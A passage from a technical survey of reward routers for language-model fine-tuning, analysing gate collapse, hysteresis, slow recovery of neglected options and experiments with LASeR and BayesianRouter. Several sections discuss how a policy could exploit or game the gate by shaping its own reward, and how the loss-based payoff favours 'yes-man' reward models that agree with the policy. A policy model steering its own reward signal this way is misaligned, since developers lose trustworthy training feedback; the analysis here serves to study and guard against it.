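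The growth eventually stops because tanh never exceeds 1, while the decay keeps rising with y. For a = 0.3, gain and decay are equal at y ≈ 2.58, where expert 1 receives about 93% of the choices and expert 2 about 7%. The mirror image, with expert 2 ahead, is equally stable, so whichever of the two identical experts leads at the start ends up with most of the choices.

The imbalance also outlasts its cause. Suppose a quirk of the data gives expert 1 an advantage of h = 0.05 for a while and then disappears. Expert 1 keeps its 93%, since that split is stable without any outside help. Kiselev also derived how large an opposing push has to be to overturn an established lead:

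H = 2γT (sinh q · cosh q − q), where cosh q = √(a/2γT)

In the example, H is about 0.042, so a push of 0.03 towards expert 2 is too weak to switch the gate. It reduces expert 1's share only to about 88%. Under the same push, a gate that started from an even split would end with 95% for expert 2. Once the push exceeds 0.042, the gate jumps to expert 2 and stays there after the push ends. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

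Load balancing changes the threshold. If each expert's score also falls by ρ times the amount by which its share exceeds one half, a − ρ replaces a in the equation. In the example, any ρ of at least 0.1 removes the two lopsided states, as would raising T to 1.5.

For N experts, Kiselev found that an even split becomes unstable when a exceeds NγT, but warned that this covers only small departures from balance. Larger departures matter in pools of four, the size that both LASeR and BayesianRouter use. With four experts, γ = 0.1 and T = 1, the threshold is 0.4. Solving the equations for a = 0.35, which is below that threshold, gives two kinds of stable outcome: the even split, and a state in which one expert receives about 84% of the choices. A large enough disturbance could move the gate from the first to the second.

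Simulations of the random version followed the equation closely. Kiselev also trained small networks with two experts to recognise handwritten digits. The experts were deliberately too small for either to do the whole task well, because with larger ones collapse would hardly have affected accuracy. A stronger built-in bias towards one expert made the load more uneven and lowered test accuracy, and a load-balancing penalty reduced both effects. In networks that used only the top-scoring expert, the gate could also stop picking the other expert entirely, and recovery was then harder than the smooth equation implies.

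The constant a is an assumption. The equation has no term for how good an expert is or how much it has learned; each choice adds to the chosen expert's score. In a mixture of experts, learning can produce this effect. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) studies the moment when two experts have just begun to differ and the gate is still nearly balanced. It assumes that a slight lean in the gate strengthens the existing difference between the experts, and shows which leans then grow. Rastegar offers this as a simplified model of early training, not as a theorem about the full system. Training can't strengthen the differences between frozen reward models, so Kiselev's equation would describe a gate over them only if choosing a reward model raised its score in some other way.

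### How slowly a neglected option recovers

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) calculates how long a softmax gate takes to return to an option it had nearly abandoned, once that option becomes useful. In the paper's basic model, each expert produces a fixed output, the gate mixes the outputs according to its weights, and gradient descent adjusts the gate's scores to bring the mixture closer to a target.

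Dropping an expert can be the best solution. Suppose three experts output the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.4, −0.2). The closest possible mixture is 60% of the first expert and 40% of the second, because any weight on the third would move the output further from the target. Xu, Deng and Zeng prove that the gate's weight on such experts tends to zero, provided the loss at some point falls below that of every worse solution where the gate could get stuck. A weight near zero is therefore not by itself evidence of a fault.

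The difficulty comes if the target changes and the neglected expert becomes the better one. Call its share of the weight x. With two experts, the share grows as

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ

where Δ is the neglected expert's advantage, measured by how much faster the loss falls when weight moves to it. The small share enters twice. When x is small, a change in the expert's score barely affects the loss, so the score receives only a weak push. The softmax function then turns any change in the score into an even smaller change in the share.

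Integrating the equation with Δ = 1 gives the time to reach an even split. The last column uses an update in which the small share appears only once, as in the multiplicative-weights method that Nguyen and colleagues used for one of their comparison ensembles.

| Starting share ε | Time with gradient descent on the scores | Time with a multiplicative update |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
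| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |

Recovery time grows roughly as 1/ε with gradient descent, where ε is the starting share, but only as log(1/ε) with the multiplicative update. With gradient descent, a starting share ten times smaller therefore makes recovery take roughly ten times longer.

The 1/ε law depends on several assumptions. Training has to follow plain gradient descent in very small steps, and the scores have to be free to move for the input in question, without being tied to other inputs through a shared network. The advantage Δ has to stay between two positive bounds during the whole recovery, and those bounds cannot depend on ε. With more than two experts there is a further condition, because the equation becomes

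dx/dt = x(1 − x)² [Λ + x(1 + ‖w‖²)Δ]

Here w lists the other experts' shares, rescaled to sum to one, and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. Λ is the covariance, among those other experts, between an expert's share and how much the loss would rise if that expert got more weight. If Λ is positive, the heavily used experts tend to be the worse ones. Gradient descent lowers their scores, which shrinks the softmax denominator, so the neglected expert gains share although its own score has hardly moved. Recovery takes time proportional to log(1/ε), as long as Λ stays clearly above zero and outweighs any disadvantage of the neglected expert. The 1/ε law holds only if Λ shrinks at least in proportion to x and is too small to cancel the advantage.

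Numerical tests matched these formulas almost exactly, but Xu, Deng and Zeng built the test cases to satisfy the assumptions. They leave estimating these quantities in naturally evolving systems to future work, although they slowed recovery in a small language model by altering its gate's gradients.

The long-run result changes when the experts can learn. An expert's output changes at a rate proportional to its share, so a rarely used expert also learns slowly. If all experts learn slowly compared with the gate, the gate at first behaves almost as if they were fixed and can concentrate heavily on a few. But Xu, Deng and Zeng prove that when all experts share one target and can produce any output, learning drives the loss to zero, the gate stops moving, and every expert keeps a positive share.

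That share may be too small to matter. The guaranteed minimum for an expert with starting share p is p / (p + e^(2C)(1 − p)), where C is inversely proportional to the experts' learning rate. For an expert that starts at 50%, the minimum is about 0.25% when C is 3. Halving the learning rate doubles C to 6 and lowers the minimum to about 0.0006%. The theorem rules out an expert disappearing completely, but it doesn't guarantee that the shares return to balance.

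Part of this applies to ArmoRM, because each training step is proportional to an objective's current weight. An objective with a weight of 0.001 therefore gets a step 500 times smaller than one with a weight of 0.5 that did equally well on the comparison. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's steps, such as Adam, may weaken this effect. LASeR and BayesianRouter have no softmax gate, so the recovery times do not apply to them.

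### Estimates that never get corrected

A bandit algorithm can stay with a poor option even when nothing changes except its estimates. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest average payoff so far. If the best option pays poorly in its first few trials by chance, its average may fall below that of a mediocre one. The algorithm then stops picking it and collects no data that could correct the average. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives conditions under which the probability of this doesn't shrink, however long the algorithm runs.

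Bandit algorithms add an exploration bonus to prevent this. In the standard version, UCB, the bonus is √(γ ln t / n), where γ is now a constant that sets its size, t counts all steps and n counts how often the algorithm has used the option. An ignored option's bonus keeps growing with t, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. In LASeR's LinUCB, a reward model's bonus for a given context depends only on the contexts in which the gate has used that model, so it stays constant while the gate uses other models.

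Assume again that every context is the number 1 and α = 1. LASeR rescales each payoff against past payoffs, so a reward model that judges every batch will average about 0.5 if its losses are steady and spread evenly around their middle. Suppose the gate has used model Q eight times, for a total payoff of 1.2. Q's expected payoff is 1.2/9 ≈ 0.13 and its bonus is 0.33, for a score of 0.47. If model P's expected payoff settles at 0.5, the gate never returns to Q, even if Q's bad results were due to chance. Real contexts vary, and a sufficiently new one would raise Q's bonus.

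BayesianRouter is less likely to get stuck this way because it chooses by random draws. Suppose P's average payoff is 0.7, known almost exactly, and an unused model Q still has its starting estimate of 0.3 with a variance of 0.02. For a pair described by a vector of length one, Q has the higher draw about once in 430 times. With 64 pairs per batch, the gate would select Q roughly once every seven batches.

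Exploration is harder if past choices change what arrives next. In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018) studied platforms, such as news sites, where satisfied users attract similar users. The options are fixed. Each new user likes option k with probability proportional to (S_k + θ_k)^α, where S_k is the option's total reward so far, θ_k is its initial popularity, and α now measures how strongly past success attracts similar users. An option gives no reward if the user doesn't like it.

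Suppose α = 1 and there are two options, P and Q, each with θ = 1. P satisfies 60% of the users who like it, and Q satisfies 90% of the users who like it. After eight payoffs from P and none from Q, a new user likes P with probability 0.9 and Q with probability 0.1, so the expected payoff is 0.54 for P and 0.09 for Q. The algorithm's estimates are correct for the current population, which its own choices produced.

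Shah and colleagues prove that the probability of UCB never receiving a payoff from the best option stays above zero unless the effect of past success is extremely weak. Choosing at random for a period and then committing to the apparent winner is also unreliable, because when α is above 1, the expected loss compared with always choosing the best option grows in proportion to the length of the run. Their own method, Balanced Exploration, repeatedly tries the option with the smallest total payoff so far, then commits to the best one. This prevents any option from reshaping the population before the algorithm has enough evidence.

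In a reward router, the policy's responses take the place of the users. Training the policy on one reward model's labels changes the responses that the gate routes next. A balanced start could keep the policy from adapting to one reward model too early, but it would only help the gate find the reward model with the highest payoff. Whether that is also the most accurate one depends on what the payoff measures.

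### What the policy's loss rewards

LASeR and BayesianRouter both use the negative of the policy's training loss as the payoff. For responses A and B to a prompt x, define the policy's margin towards A as

m = log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))

A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of A, relative to the reference model, more than that of B. The DPO loss then takes one of two values:

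if the reward model labels A better: log(1 + e^(−βm))

if it labels B better: log(1 + e^(βm))

The second minus the first is exactly βm. With β = 1, the setting that Wu and Lu used, the values are as follows.

| Policy's margin towards A | Loss if the label says A | Loss if the label says B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

This calculation does not use the quality of the two responses. If the margin is 1, a reward model that labels A as better receives a payoff higher by 1, whether or not A is the better response.

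A reward model's average loss has two parts. The first is the average of log(1 + e^(−β|m|)), which is the same for every reward model that judges the same pairs. The second is the sum of β|m| over the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the policy, divided by the total number of pairs. The gate therefore learns to favour reward models that agree with the policy, and a disagreement adds most to the loss where the policy's margin is largest. Suppose the policy favours the better response in six pairs out of ten, with β|m| = 1 for every pair. A reward model that repeats the policy's preferences labels four pairs wrongly but has an average loss of 0.313, while one that labels all ten correctly has an average loss of 0.713.

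The choice can then become self-confirming, because the policy trains on the chosen labels. Suppose that, on some pairs, reward model P always labels A better and reward model Q always labels B better. If P supplies a share p of the labels, the average DPO update to the margin m is proportional to p − σ(βm), so training moves the margin until σ(βm) equals p. If P supplies 60% of the labels, βm settles at log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and P's payoff is then 0.41 higher than Q's.

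Suppose a softmax gate with temperature T sets P's new share from this difference, and the policy then settles again. With T = 0.5, P's share rises from 60% to 69%, then to 84% and 96%. With T = 2, it falls from 60% to 55% and then to 53%. An early lead can grow only when T is below 1. The policy's adaptation plays the role of Kiselev's constant a, while both reward models stay frozen. The gate may end up with either model, depending only on which had the early lead. LASeR and BayesianRouter use other selection rules and rescale their payoffs, so this threshold does not apply to them directly, but their payoffs create the same kind of feedback.

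### When agreement is a good guide

Agreement has no effect at the start of training, when every margin is zero. BayesianRouter normally keeps its reference model fixed, which lets margins build up over the whole run. In LASeR, the margins return to zero at the start of each round, while the gate's records carry over. Rescaling can magnify small early differences. If the 20th and 80th percentiles of past losses are 0.68 and 0.70, a difference of 0.01 covers half the payoff scale.

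LASeR measures the loss after the policy has trained on the batch. When the margins start at zero, a small training step lowers that loss most if the labels push the policy in a common direction, and least if their pushes cancel. Labels that follow a consistent pattern therefore receive a higher payoff than random ones, so the payoff rewards consistency rather than agreement. This partly supports Nguyen and colleagues' argument for the payoff. But the pattern need not be a good one, since reversing every label would, to a first approximation, lower the DPO loss by the same amount. A reward model that always preferred the longer answer could also do well.

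The extra loss term that LASeR uses for reasoning tasks again favours reward models that agree with the policy, starting at the first training step. The term is the negative log-probability per token of the response labelled "better", with no reference model to cancel it. If the policy gives response A an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and response B −0.6, the loss is 0.4 when A is labelled better and 0.6 when B is. A lower loss gives the gate a higher reward, so the gate is rewarded more for choosing a reward model that prefers A, the response to which the policy already assigns the higher probability per token.

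Nguyen and colleagues point out that none of this would matter much if the policy's preferences were usually right. They argue that training normally starts from a model that has already learned from example answers, so it has some ability to tell good responses from bad. As evidence, they measured the probabilities that Llama-3-8B gave to the better and worse responses in RewardBench. The differences clustered near zero, with a slight lean towards the better response. But these are raw probabilities, so they are more relevant to the extra term for reasoning tasks than to the DPO loss, which compares the policy with its reference.

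The value of a slight lean can be estimated. Suppose the policy ranks a share s of pairs correctly, a reward model ranks a share q correctly, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a share

(1 − s) + (2s − 1)q

If s is above one half, a more accurate reward model agrees with the policy more often. But if s is 0.55, a ten-percentage-point increase in accuracy raises agreement by only one point.

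Wu and Lu provide evidence that the signal can be better than this. In their simulation with known labels, choosing reward models at random gave 84.5% correct labels, their usual payoff gave 85.7%, and an alternative payoff gave 87.7%. The alternative payoff is 1 if the chosen reward model's loss is no higher than the pool's average, and 0 otherwise. By the derivation above, a reward model earns that 1 only if it agrees with the policy's margin or if the whole pool gives the same label. So the variant closest to a pure test of agreement also produced the most accurate labels.

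The pool probably explains much of this. Its four reward models labeled 78% to 88% of the pairs correctly, so a policy trained on their labels would mostly learn correct preferences, and a label that agreed with the policy would probably be correct. The best single reward model reached 87.7%, so the gate may have done little more than pick that model. Nguyen and colleagues got worse results on reasoning tasks when they replaced the loss with a payoff based on correct final answers, so a payoff closer to the truth does not always train a better policy.

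Agreement is least reliable when a reward model shares the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly. Reward model Q is right on 90, with errors independent of the policy's, so it agrees with the policy on about 66. Reward model P is right on only 80, but its 20 errors all fall among the policy's 30, so it agrees with the policy on 90. If every margin is 1, P's average loss is 0.41 and Q's is 0.65. The gate would favour P, although Q makes half as many errors.

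This can happen when a reward model and the policy share an origin. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the gate could "spuriously" favour a reward model based on the same model as the policy. They connect this to earlier findings that language models prefer their own writing when they act as judges. Their scoring method adds to the concern, because each reward model is a language model that scores a response by the log-probability it gives to that response. A reward model closely related to the policy would therefore tend to give high scores to whatever the policy is likely to write.

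Their experiments come close to this case. One of their policies is a version of Mistral-7B, and one of the four reward models in their main pool, Zephyr-7B-Alpha, is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Wu and Lu also trained a policy based on Llama 3 with a pool that included a reward model based on Llama 3.2. The Llama 3.2 reward model was the most accurate of their four on *RewardBench 2*, so frequent use of it could be due to either its accuracy or its resemblance to the policy.

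A reward model fitted to a minority's comparisons is at a similar disadvantage even when it makes no mistakes. If the policy has learned the majority's preferences, the minority's reward model disagrees with it on exactly the pairs that the two groups dispute, and the reward model's payoff on those pairs falls as the policy's margin grows.

### Which loops can affect which reward routers

| Loop | What has to change during training | Where it could occur |
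|---|---|---|
| The chosen expert learns more, so the gate chooses it more | The experts and the gate | MoRE, MiCRo |
| A small softmax weight receives only weak pushes | The gate | ArmoRM, while its gate is in training |
| The gate stops testing an option, so a low estimate stays low | The gate | LASeR; less easily BayesianRouter |
| The policy adapts to the chosen reward model, which raises that model's payoff | The policy and the gate | LASeR, BayesianRouter |

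Only the loop in the first row needs trainable experts. MoRE and MiCRo are vulnerable to it because they train their reward functions together with the gate, but both also include something that counteracts it. MoRE adds random noise to the gate's scores, which works like a higher temperature in Kiselev's model. MiCRo has a term that pushes each prompt's weights towards equality, much as ρ does.

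The outside gates of DMoERM, RODOS and ARLISS avoid all four loops because they learn from fixed category or dataset labels, which neither the gates' past choices nor the policy can change. SAW has no learned gate, and its feedback runs in the opposite direction because a reward loses weight as the policy's responses get more similar scores on it.

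## Training experiments with reward routers

Of the routers described so far, only LASeR and BayesianRouter keep learning from the policy's loss while the policy trains, so their experiments could show whether that feedback does harm in practice. The experiments mainly test whether a router produces a better policy than a single reward model or an ensemble. They also provide useful evidence about collapse and the quality of the payoff, much of it from side experiments.

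### LASeR against single reward models and ensembles

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with a pool of four reward models: Zephyr-7B-Alpha, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Eurus-7B-KTO and OLMo-7B-Instruct. For reasoning, they used StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several steps of commonsense reasoning), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). All three have known answers, so the figures below are percentages of correct answers after training.

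| Source of the training labels | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (example answers only) | 80.41 | 69.43 | 65.66 | 71.83 |
| One reward model, average of four runs | 82.62 | 71.57 | 66.67 | 73.62 |
| Mean score of all four | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| Gate trained on RewardBench labels | 83.13 | 72.73 | 67.96 | 74.60 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
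| Zephyr, best on the leaderboard | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| The four reward models in turn | 83.90 | 72.94 | 68.02 | 74.95 |
| Qwen, best in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
| Pairs on which the four agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | **68.35** | 75.41 |
| LASeR | **85.96** | **74.75** | 68.24 | **76.32** |

LASeR beat Zephyr by 1.45 points and score averaging by 2.67, but its lead over the better alternatives was smaller. Qwen was the best single reward model for these tasks, and one ensemble did better than Qwen by drawing 100 pairs per prompt and keeping the ten on which the reward models agreed most. Nguyen and colleagues ran both LASeR and this ensemble five times. LASeR led by 1.8 points on StrategyQA and 1.3 on GSM8K, well outside the variation between runs, but its lead of 0.25 on MMLU could be chance.

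Choosing reward models at random did about as well as Zephyr and slightly better than the gate trained on RewardBench's human labels. It also beat the average single-model run by more than a point. Part of LASeR's gain may therefore come from using several reward models, however they are chosen. Training time complicates this comparison, because the policies with random choice took longer to converge and trained for 25 rounds instead of ten.

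Matching reward models to prompts probably contributed little on these three benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues also ran LASeR with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that ignores the input and learns a single set of probabilities for the whole pool. LASeR averaged 76.39 across the benchmarks with Exp3 and 76.32 with the usual LinUCB. The similar scores make sense for GSM8K, where every prompt is a school mathematics problem, but less so for MMLU, which covers many subjects.

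The gain also did not depend on continued feedback from the policy. In another run, Nguyen and colleagues froze a gate that had finished learning on WildChat and used it to train a new policy on the reasoning tasks. The average was 76.24, almost the same as before. A developer who worries that a policy might exploit the gate could therefore freeze the gate with little effect on performance, at least on tasks like these. Freezing stops the policy's loss from changing the gate, although LASeR's gate still takes its input from the policy's embeddings.

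On the WildChat conversations, which have no answer key, GPT-4o compared the policies' responses in pairs, with a correction for length. LASeR's policy won 56.3% of comparisons with the policy trained on Zephyr alone, 66.7% with the one trained on OLMo alone, 72.7% with the one trained on averaged scores, and 78.3% with the one trained on randomly chosen reward models. Choosing reward models at random seems to have produced a worse policy here than using the weakest one alone. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that conflicting labels were the cause, since their reward models disagreed more on WildChat than on MMLU. Choosing the right reward model appears to matter more when the prompts are varied and the reward models disagree.

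LASeR also led with other policies. With Mistral-7B, its reasoning average was 60.74, compared with 59.30 for Zephyr alone. With a 32-billion-parameter policy and a pool of larger reward models, it won 54.4% of comparisons with the best single reward model. In the Mistral experiment, the payoff could favour Zephyr because Zephyr and the policy share an origin. Utilisation figures would make that result more informative, but Nguyen and colleagues report them only for other experiments.

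### Which reward models LASeR used

On WildChat's mathematics prompts, LASeR's gate chose Qwen about half the time and rarely chose Eurus or OLMo. On creative writing it chose Eurus and OLMo about 20% more often than Qwen. RewardBench ranks the models similarly, with Qwen leading Eurus and OLMo by 15 to 20 points on reasoning and trailing them by nearly 40 on chat. The gate had no access to those scores, so the match is good evidence that the payoff carries some information about quality. The gate's choices also changed with the type of prompt, which is evidence against collapse. Sorting the WildChat prompts into single-category batches made this pattern easier to learn.

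Nguyen and colleagues then used the WildChat gate to pick a reward model for each prompt in RewardBench. The chosen models agreed with the human labels more often than any single reward model did across the whole benchmark.

Selection was more lopsided on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents. Training on them takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues left the policy unchanged and used the selected reward model to pick the best of several responses. For question answering, the gate used Zephyr and Qwen almost equally. For summarisation, Zephyr's utilisation exceeded the next model's by 59%, and for few-shot learning (answering after a few examples) by 31%. The weakest reward model received under 3% of inputs. If the 59% is a difference in percentage points, Zephyr's share of the summarisation inputs must have been between about 72% and 80%.

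For summarisation, this concentration looks like sound selection. The score is Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Zephyr alone scored 34.26 and LASeR 34.13, so the gate gained nothing over always using Zephyr. Averaging all four reward models gave 32.38 and choosing one at random gave 31.57, so spreading the inputs evenly would have made the summaries worse by this measure.

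A share under 3% would be a sign of collapse if the gate kept routing inputs away from the weakest reward model even when that model would have judged them most accurately. Utilisation alone can't show whether this happened, so a developer would have to run the rarely used model on a random sample of inputs and compare its verdicts, and those of the chosen models, with trusted labels. Checking early and late parts of training separately would also help, because the total can look varied even if the gate used several reward models at first and then settled on one.

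### Noisy scores and irrelevant metrics

Nguyen and colleagues also tested LASeR on GSM8K with random noise added to the reward models' scores. At a noise level of 0.3, LASeR lost 0.55 points of accuracy on average, while a baseline that used the reward models in turn lost 1.6. The version of LASeR that uses Exp3 lost 0.26.

A second test replaced the reward models with automatic metrics for reasoning, such as informativeness and faithfulness, and then added metrics known to correlate poorly with human judgment. LASeR lost 0.13 points on average, and taking turns lost 2.15. Taking turns is easy to beat here because it has to give every irrelevant metric a share of the labels.

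Perplexity, one of the metrics in this pool, provides a small test of the worry that the payoff rewards agreement with the policy. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, so a gate that favours agreement might tend to choose it. Used alone, perplexity left Llama-3-8B's reasoning average at 71.79, no better than before training. A gate that had settled on perplexity should have ended near that figure, but LASeR reached 74.71, slightly above the 74.37 from informativeness alone. The test is weak because most responses had nearly identical perplexity, so labels based on it would be close to random and wouldn't keep the loss low for long.

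### BayesianRouter, and a second test of LASeR

Wu and Lu, who presented BayesianRouter at ICLR 2026, started with a version of Llama 3 already fine-tuned on example answers. Their router chose among the four small reward models in the first table. For general instructions, they trained the policy for one pass over 20,000 prompts. GPT-4 then compared its responses with the starting model's on three benchmarks, so a score of 50 means no improvement. They ran separate training for GSM8K and MMLU, whose columns give the percentage of correct answers.

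| Source of the training labels | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 67.63 | 54.29 |
| Random reward model for each pair | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 51.25 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B alone | 60.37 | 52.50 | 62.00 | 74.53 | 56.28 |
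| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.22 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter without human labels | 60.99 | 53.75 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter's gate, fixed after human labels | 61.61 | 57.50 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| BayesianRouter, full system | **63.23** | **58.75** | **66.20** | **75.66** | **57.39** |

BayesianRouter has the highest score in every column, but by small margins. Its lead over the best single reward model amounts to two prompts out of 80 on MT-Bench, 15 problems out of 1,319 on GSM8K, and ten questions out of 2,809 on MMLU. Wu and Lu don't report how much these results vary across repeated runs. BayesianRouter's five scores come from only three training runs, because the same policy produced all the instruction-following scores.

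The gate seems to need both human labels and the policy's loss to learn well. Trained on human labels alone, it did about as well as using GRM-Llama3.2-3B for every pair, and trained on the policy's loss alone, it did worse than that model on four of the five benchmarks.

The table is also the closest thing to an independent replication of LASeR, and LASeR's advantage did not reappear. LASeR beat random choice on four of the five benchmarks but fell short of the majority vote and GRM-Llama3.2-3B on all five. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, it had beaten every individual reward model and had a higher average than every ensemble. The difference could come from the pool of reward models, the shorter training or implementation details. Wu and Lu may also have spent less effort tuning LASeR because it was a competitor to their own system.

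Their further explanation is that, in their experience, LinUCB "often collapses to a single fixed arm after a few batches" (an arm is one of the options a bandit can pick). They think it collapses because the gate has few observations of each reward model and sees similar contexts every time, so it stops exploring too early. The mathematics supports this, since when contexts hardly vary, LinUCB may never again try a reward model that had a few unlucky payoffs.

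But Wu and Lu don't report how often the gate settled on one reward model, which model it settled on, how many runs they did, or any utilisation figures. Their conference poster makes a weaker claim, that such algorithms "may prematurely lock onto" poor reward models. LASeR's scores in the table are within 1.25 points of Skywork's in every column, as they would be if the gate had settled on Skywork early, but a mixture of reward models could produce similar scores. The varied utilisation that Nguyen and colleagues found doesn't contradict the claim, because their single-category batches gave LinUCB contexts that differed more from one another. LASeR may work well when prompts are sorted by category but collapse onto one reward model when they are mixed.

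Neither team tracked a gold reward, the score from a separate and more trusted judge, over a long training run. Doing so would show whether responses get worse while the reward from the gate and the reward models stays high. The payoffs that Nguyen and colleagues plotted on GSM8K levelled off after six to eight rounds, but a payoff based on the policy's loss could stay level while quality fell. BayesianRouter's policy passed through its prompts only once, in about 1,250 batches. If a policy takes longer than that to start exploiting the gate, these experiments would not have shown it.

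### Replaying pairs with known labels

Wu and Lu checked the gate's choices of reward model directly, since a better final policy doesn't prove that those choices were right. They replaced the policy's own responses with 2,939 pairs from *RewardBench 2* that already had human labels. The gate picked a reward model to label each pair, and the policy trained on the reward models' labels.

| Source of the training labels | Correct labels (%) | AlpacaEval 2 after training |
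|---|---|---|
| Mistral-RM alone | 77.61 | 53.05 |
| Random reward model for each pair | 84.48 | 53.55 |
| LASeR | 85.54 | 55.20 |
| Majority vote | 85.64 | 55.66 |
| BayesianRouter without human labels | 85.68 | 55.78 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 87.65 | 56.14 |
| BayesianRouter's gate, fixed after human labels | 87.92 | 56.72 |
| BayesianRouter | **88.23** | **57.63** |

In these eight rows, more accurate labels always go with a better policy. This supports Wu and Lu's view that BayesianRouter's gains come from more accurate labels.

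Most of the improvement over random choice comes from the human labels, though. The full system is 3.75 points more accurate than random choice, and the fixed gate accounts for 3.44 of those points. Learning from the policy's loss adds the other 0.31, or about nine pairs. A gate that learns only from the policy's loss is 1.2 points more accurate than random choice and two points less accurate than GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The policy's loss is therefore informative in this pool, but a developer who relied on it alone would have gotten better labels by using the most accurate reward model for every input.

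Even the full system beats that reward model by only 17 pairs. Much of that lead could be due to chance, particularly since up to three pairs share the same prompt and preferred response. In a separate test, a version of the fixed gate averaged 88.35% on new data over three runs, slightly more than the full system scored in the replay.

Wu and Lu had trained the fixed gate partly on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and it did much better on data from that set. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, its choices were right 90.31% of the time, compared with 81.43% for the best single reward model and 83.17% for a majority vote. On *RewardBench 2*, which was not in its training data, its lead over the best single reward model fell from almost nine points to 0.27. The gate had apparently learned which reward models agree with HelpSteer3's annotators on which kinds of pair, and little of that helped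 on *RewardBench 2*.

The results by domain support the same conclusion. Always using Skywork for mathematics would have given 90.05% correct labels, compared with 86.83% for the gate. On precise instructions, the gate scored 65.60%, slightly below random choice. It beat the domain's best reward model only on factuality. Doubts about how the gate handles new data matter in ordinary training too, because the policy writes responses that are not among the gate's labelled examples.

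Wu and Lu conclude that a gate needs to adapt during training, but the replay is only a limited test of this. It lasted about 46 batches of 64 pairs, less than 4% of the main run. The policy also generated none of the responses, so it could not influence the gate's input. In ordinary training, influencing that input would be the most direct way to game the gate.

The replay can't reveal exclusion either, because each pair has one response marked as better and no record of how different groups would have judged it. A gate that always sent disputed pairs to the majority's reward model could score 100% if the labels followed the majority. Wu and Lu's method could measure exclusion if separate groups labeled the same pairs. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments have the same gap, since correct answers and GPT-4o's overall verdicts contain no information about groups.

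### Changing the payoff

Both teams tried payoffs other than the policy's own loss on the chosen labels. Nguyen and colleagues used the correct answers to the reasoning questions. Their alternative payoff was 1 if the response labelled "better" had the right final answer and the other did not, −1 if it was the other way round, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. LASeR then averaged 73.87, compared with 76.32 for its usual payoff. (The table for this test prints 76.24, but its three scores are the same ones that average 76.32.)

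This result is strange because the alternative payoff directly measures whether a reward model labels pairs correctly, yet the policy did even worse than when reward models were chosen at random. One possible reason is that many pairs had two right answers or two wrong ones, so the payoff was 0 whichever reward model the gate chose. The gate could then have settled on a mediocre reward model, which would fit the score here being close to 73.62, the average for single-model runs. A correct final answer can also follow from poor reasoning. Without repeated runs or utilisation figures, the result is weak evidence that the policy's loss is a better payoff in general.

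Wu and Lu instead compared reward models with one another on the same pair. Their full version compares the chosen reward model's loss with the average loss of the whole pool, while a lighter version averages the losses of only three randomly sampled reward models. They tested both in the replay, without the human-label prior.

| Payoff | Correct labels (%) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
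| Usual: loss compared with the batch | 85.68 | 55.78 | 67.78 |
| Loss compared with three reward models | 87.38 | 56.12 | 67.85 |
| Loss compared with the whole pool | **87.72** | **56.50** | **68.46** |

Comparing reward models on the same pair removes the effect of some pairs being harder than others. With the full version, the gate labelled pairs almost as accurately as the fixed gate, which had learned from human labels. But this requires running three or four reward models on every pair, which loses the main computational advantage of hard routing. Wu and Lu therefore kept the payoff that takes less compute.

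In the final version of their paper, Wu and Lu also answer the objection that a payoff based on the policy's loss favours "yes-man" reward models, which approve of whatever the policy already does. They argue that such a model can have a low loss only on a narrow range of responses. The gate keeps trying other reward models, whose labels soon move the policy out of that range, and the yes-man model's loss rises. They add that good reward models tend to be consistent, which keeps the loss low over time.

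The first argument depends on the other reward models supplying enough labels to move the policy, but they supply few if the gate already favours a yes-man model. The second argument doesn't rule out a reward model that is consistently wrong. Wu and Lu consider their results evidence that the gate avoids yes-man models, but all four reward models in their pool were strong for their size. A harder test would add a reward model that copies the policy's preferences and measure how much the gate uses it.

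### An agent in place of a trained gate

In *RLAR*, a 2026 system, a large language model picks a reward model after reading the prompt, the response and descriptions of the available reward models. It can also search the internet for more reward models, or write programs that check mathematical answers and test code. Because this selector doesn't learn from the policy's loss, the policy can't influence it by fitting some labels more easily than others, but could still influence it through the responses it writes.

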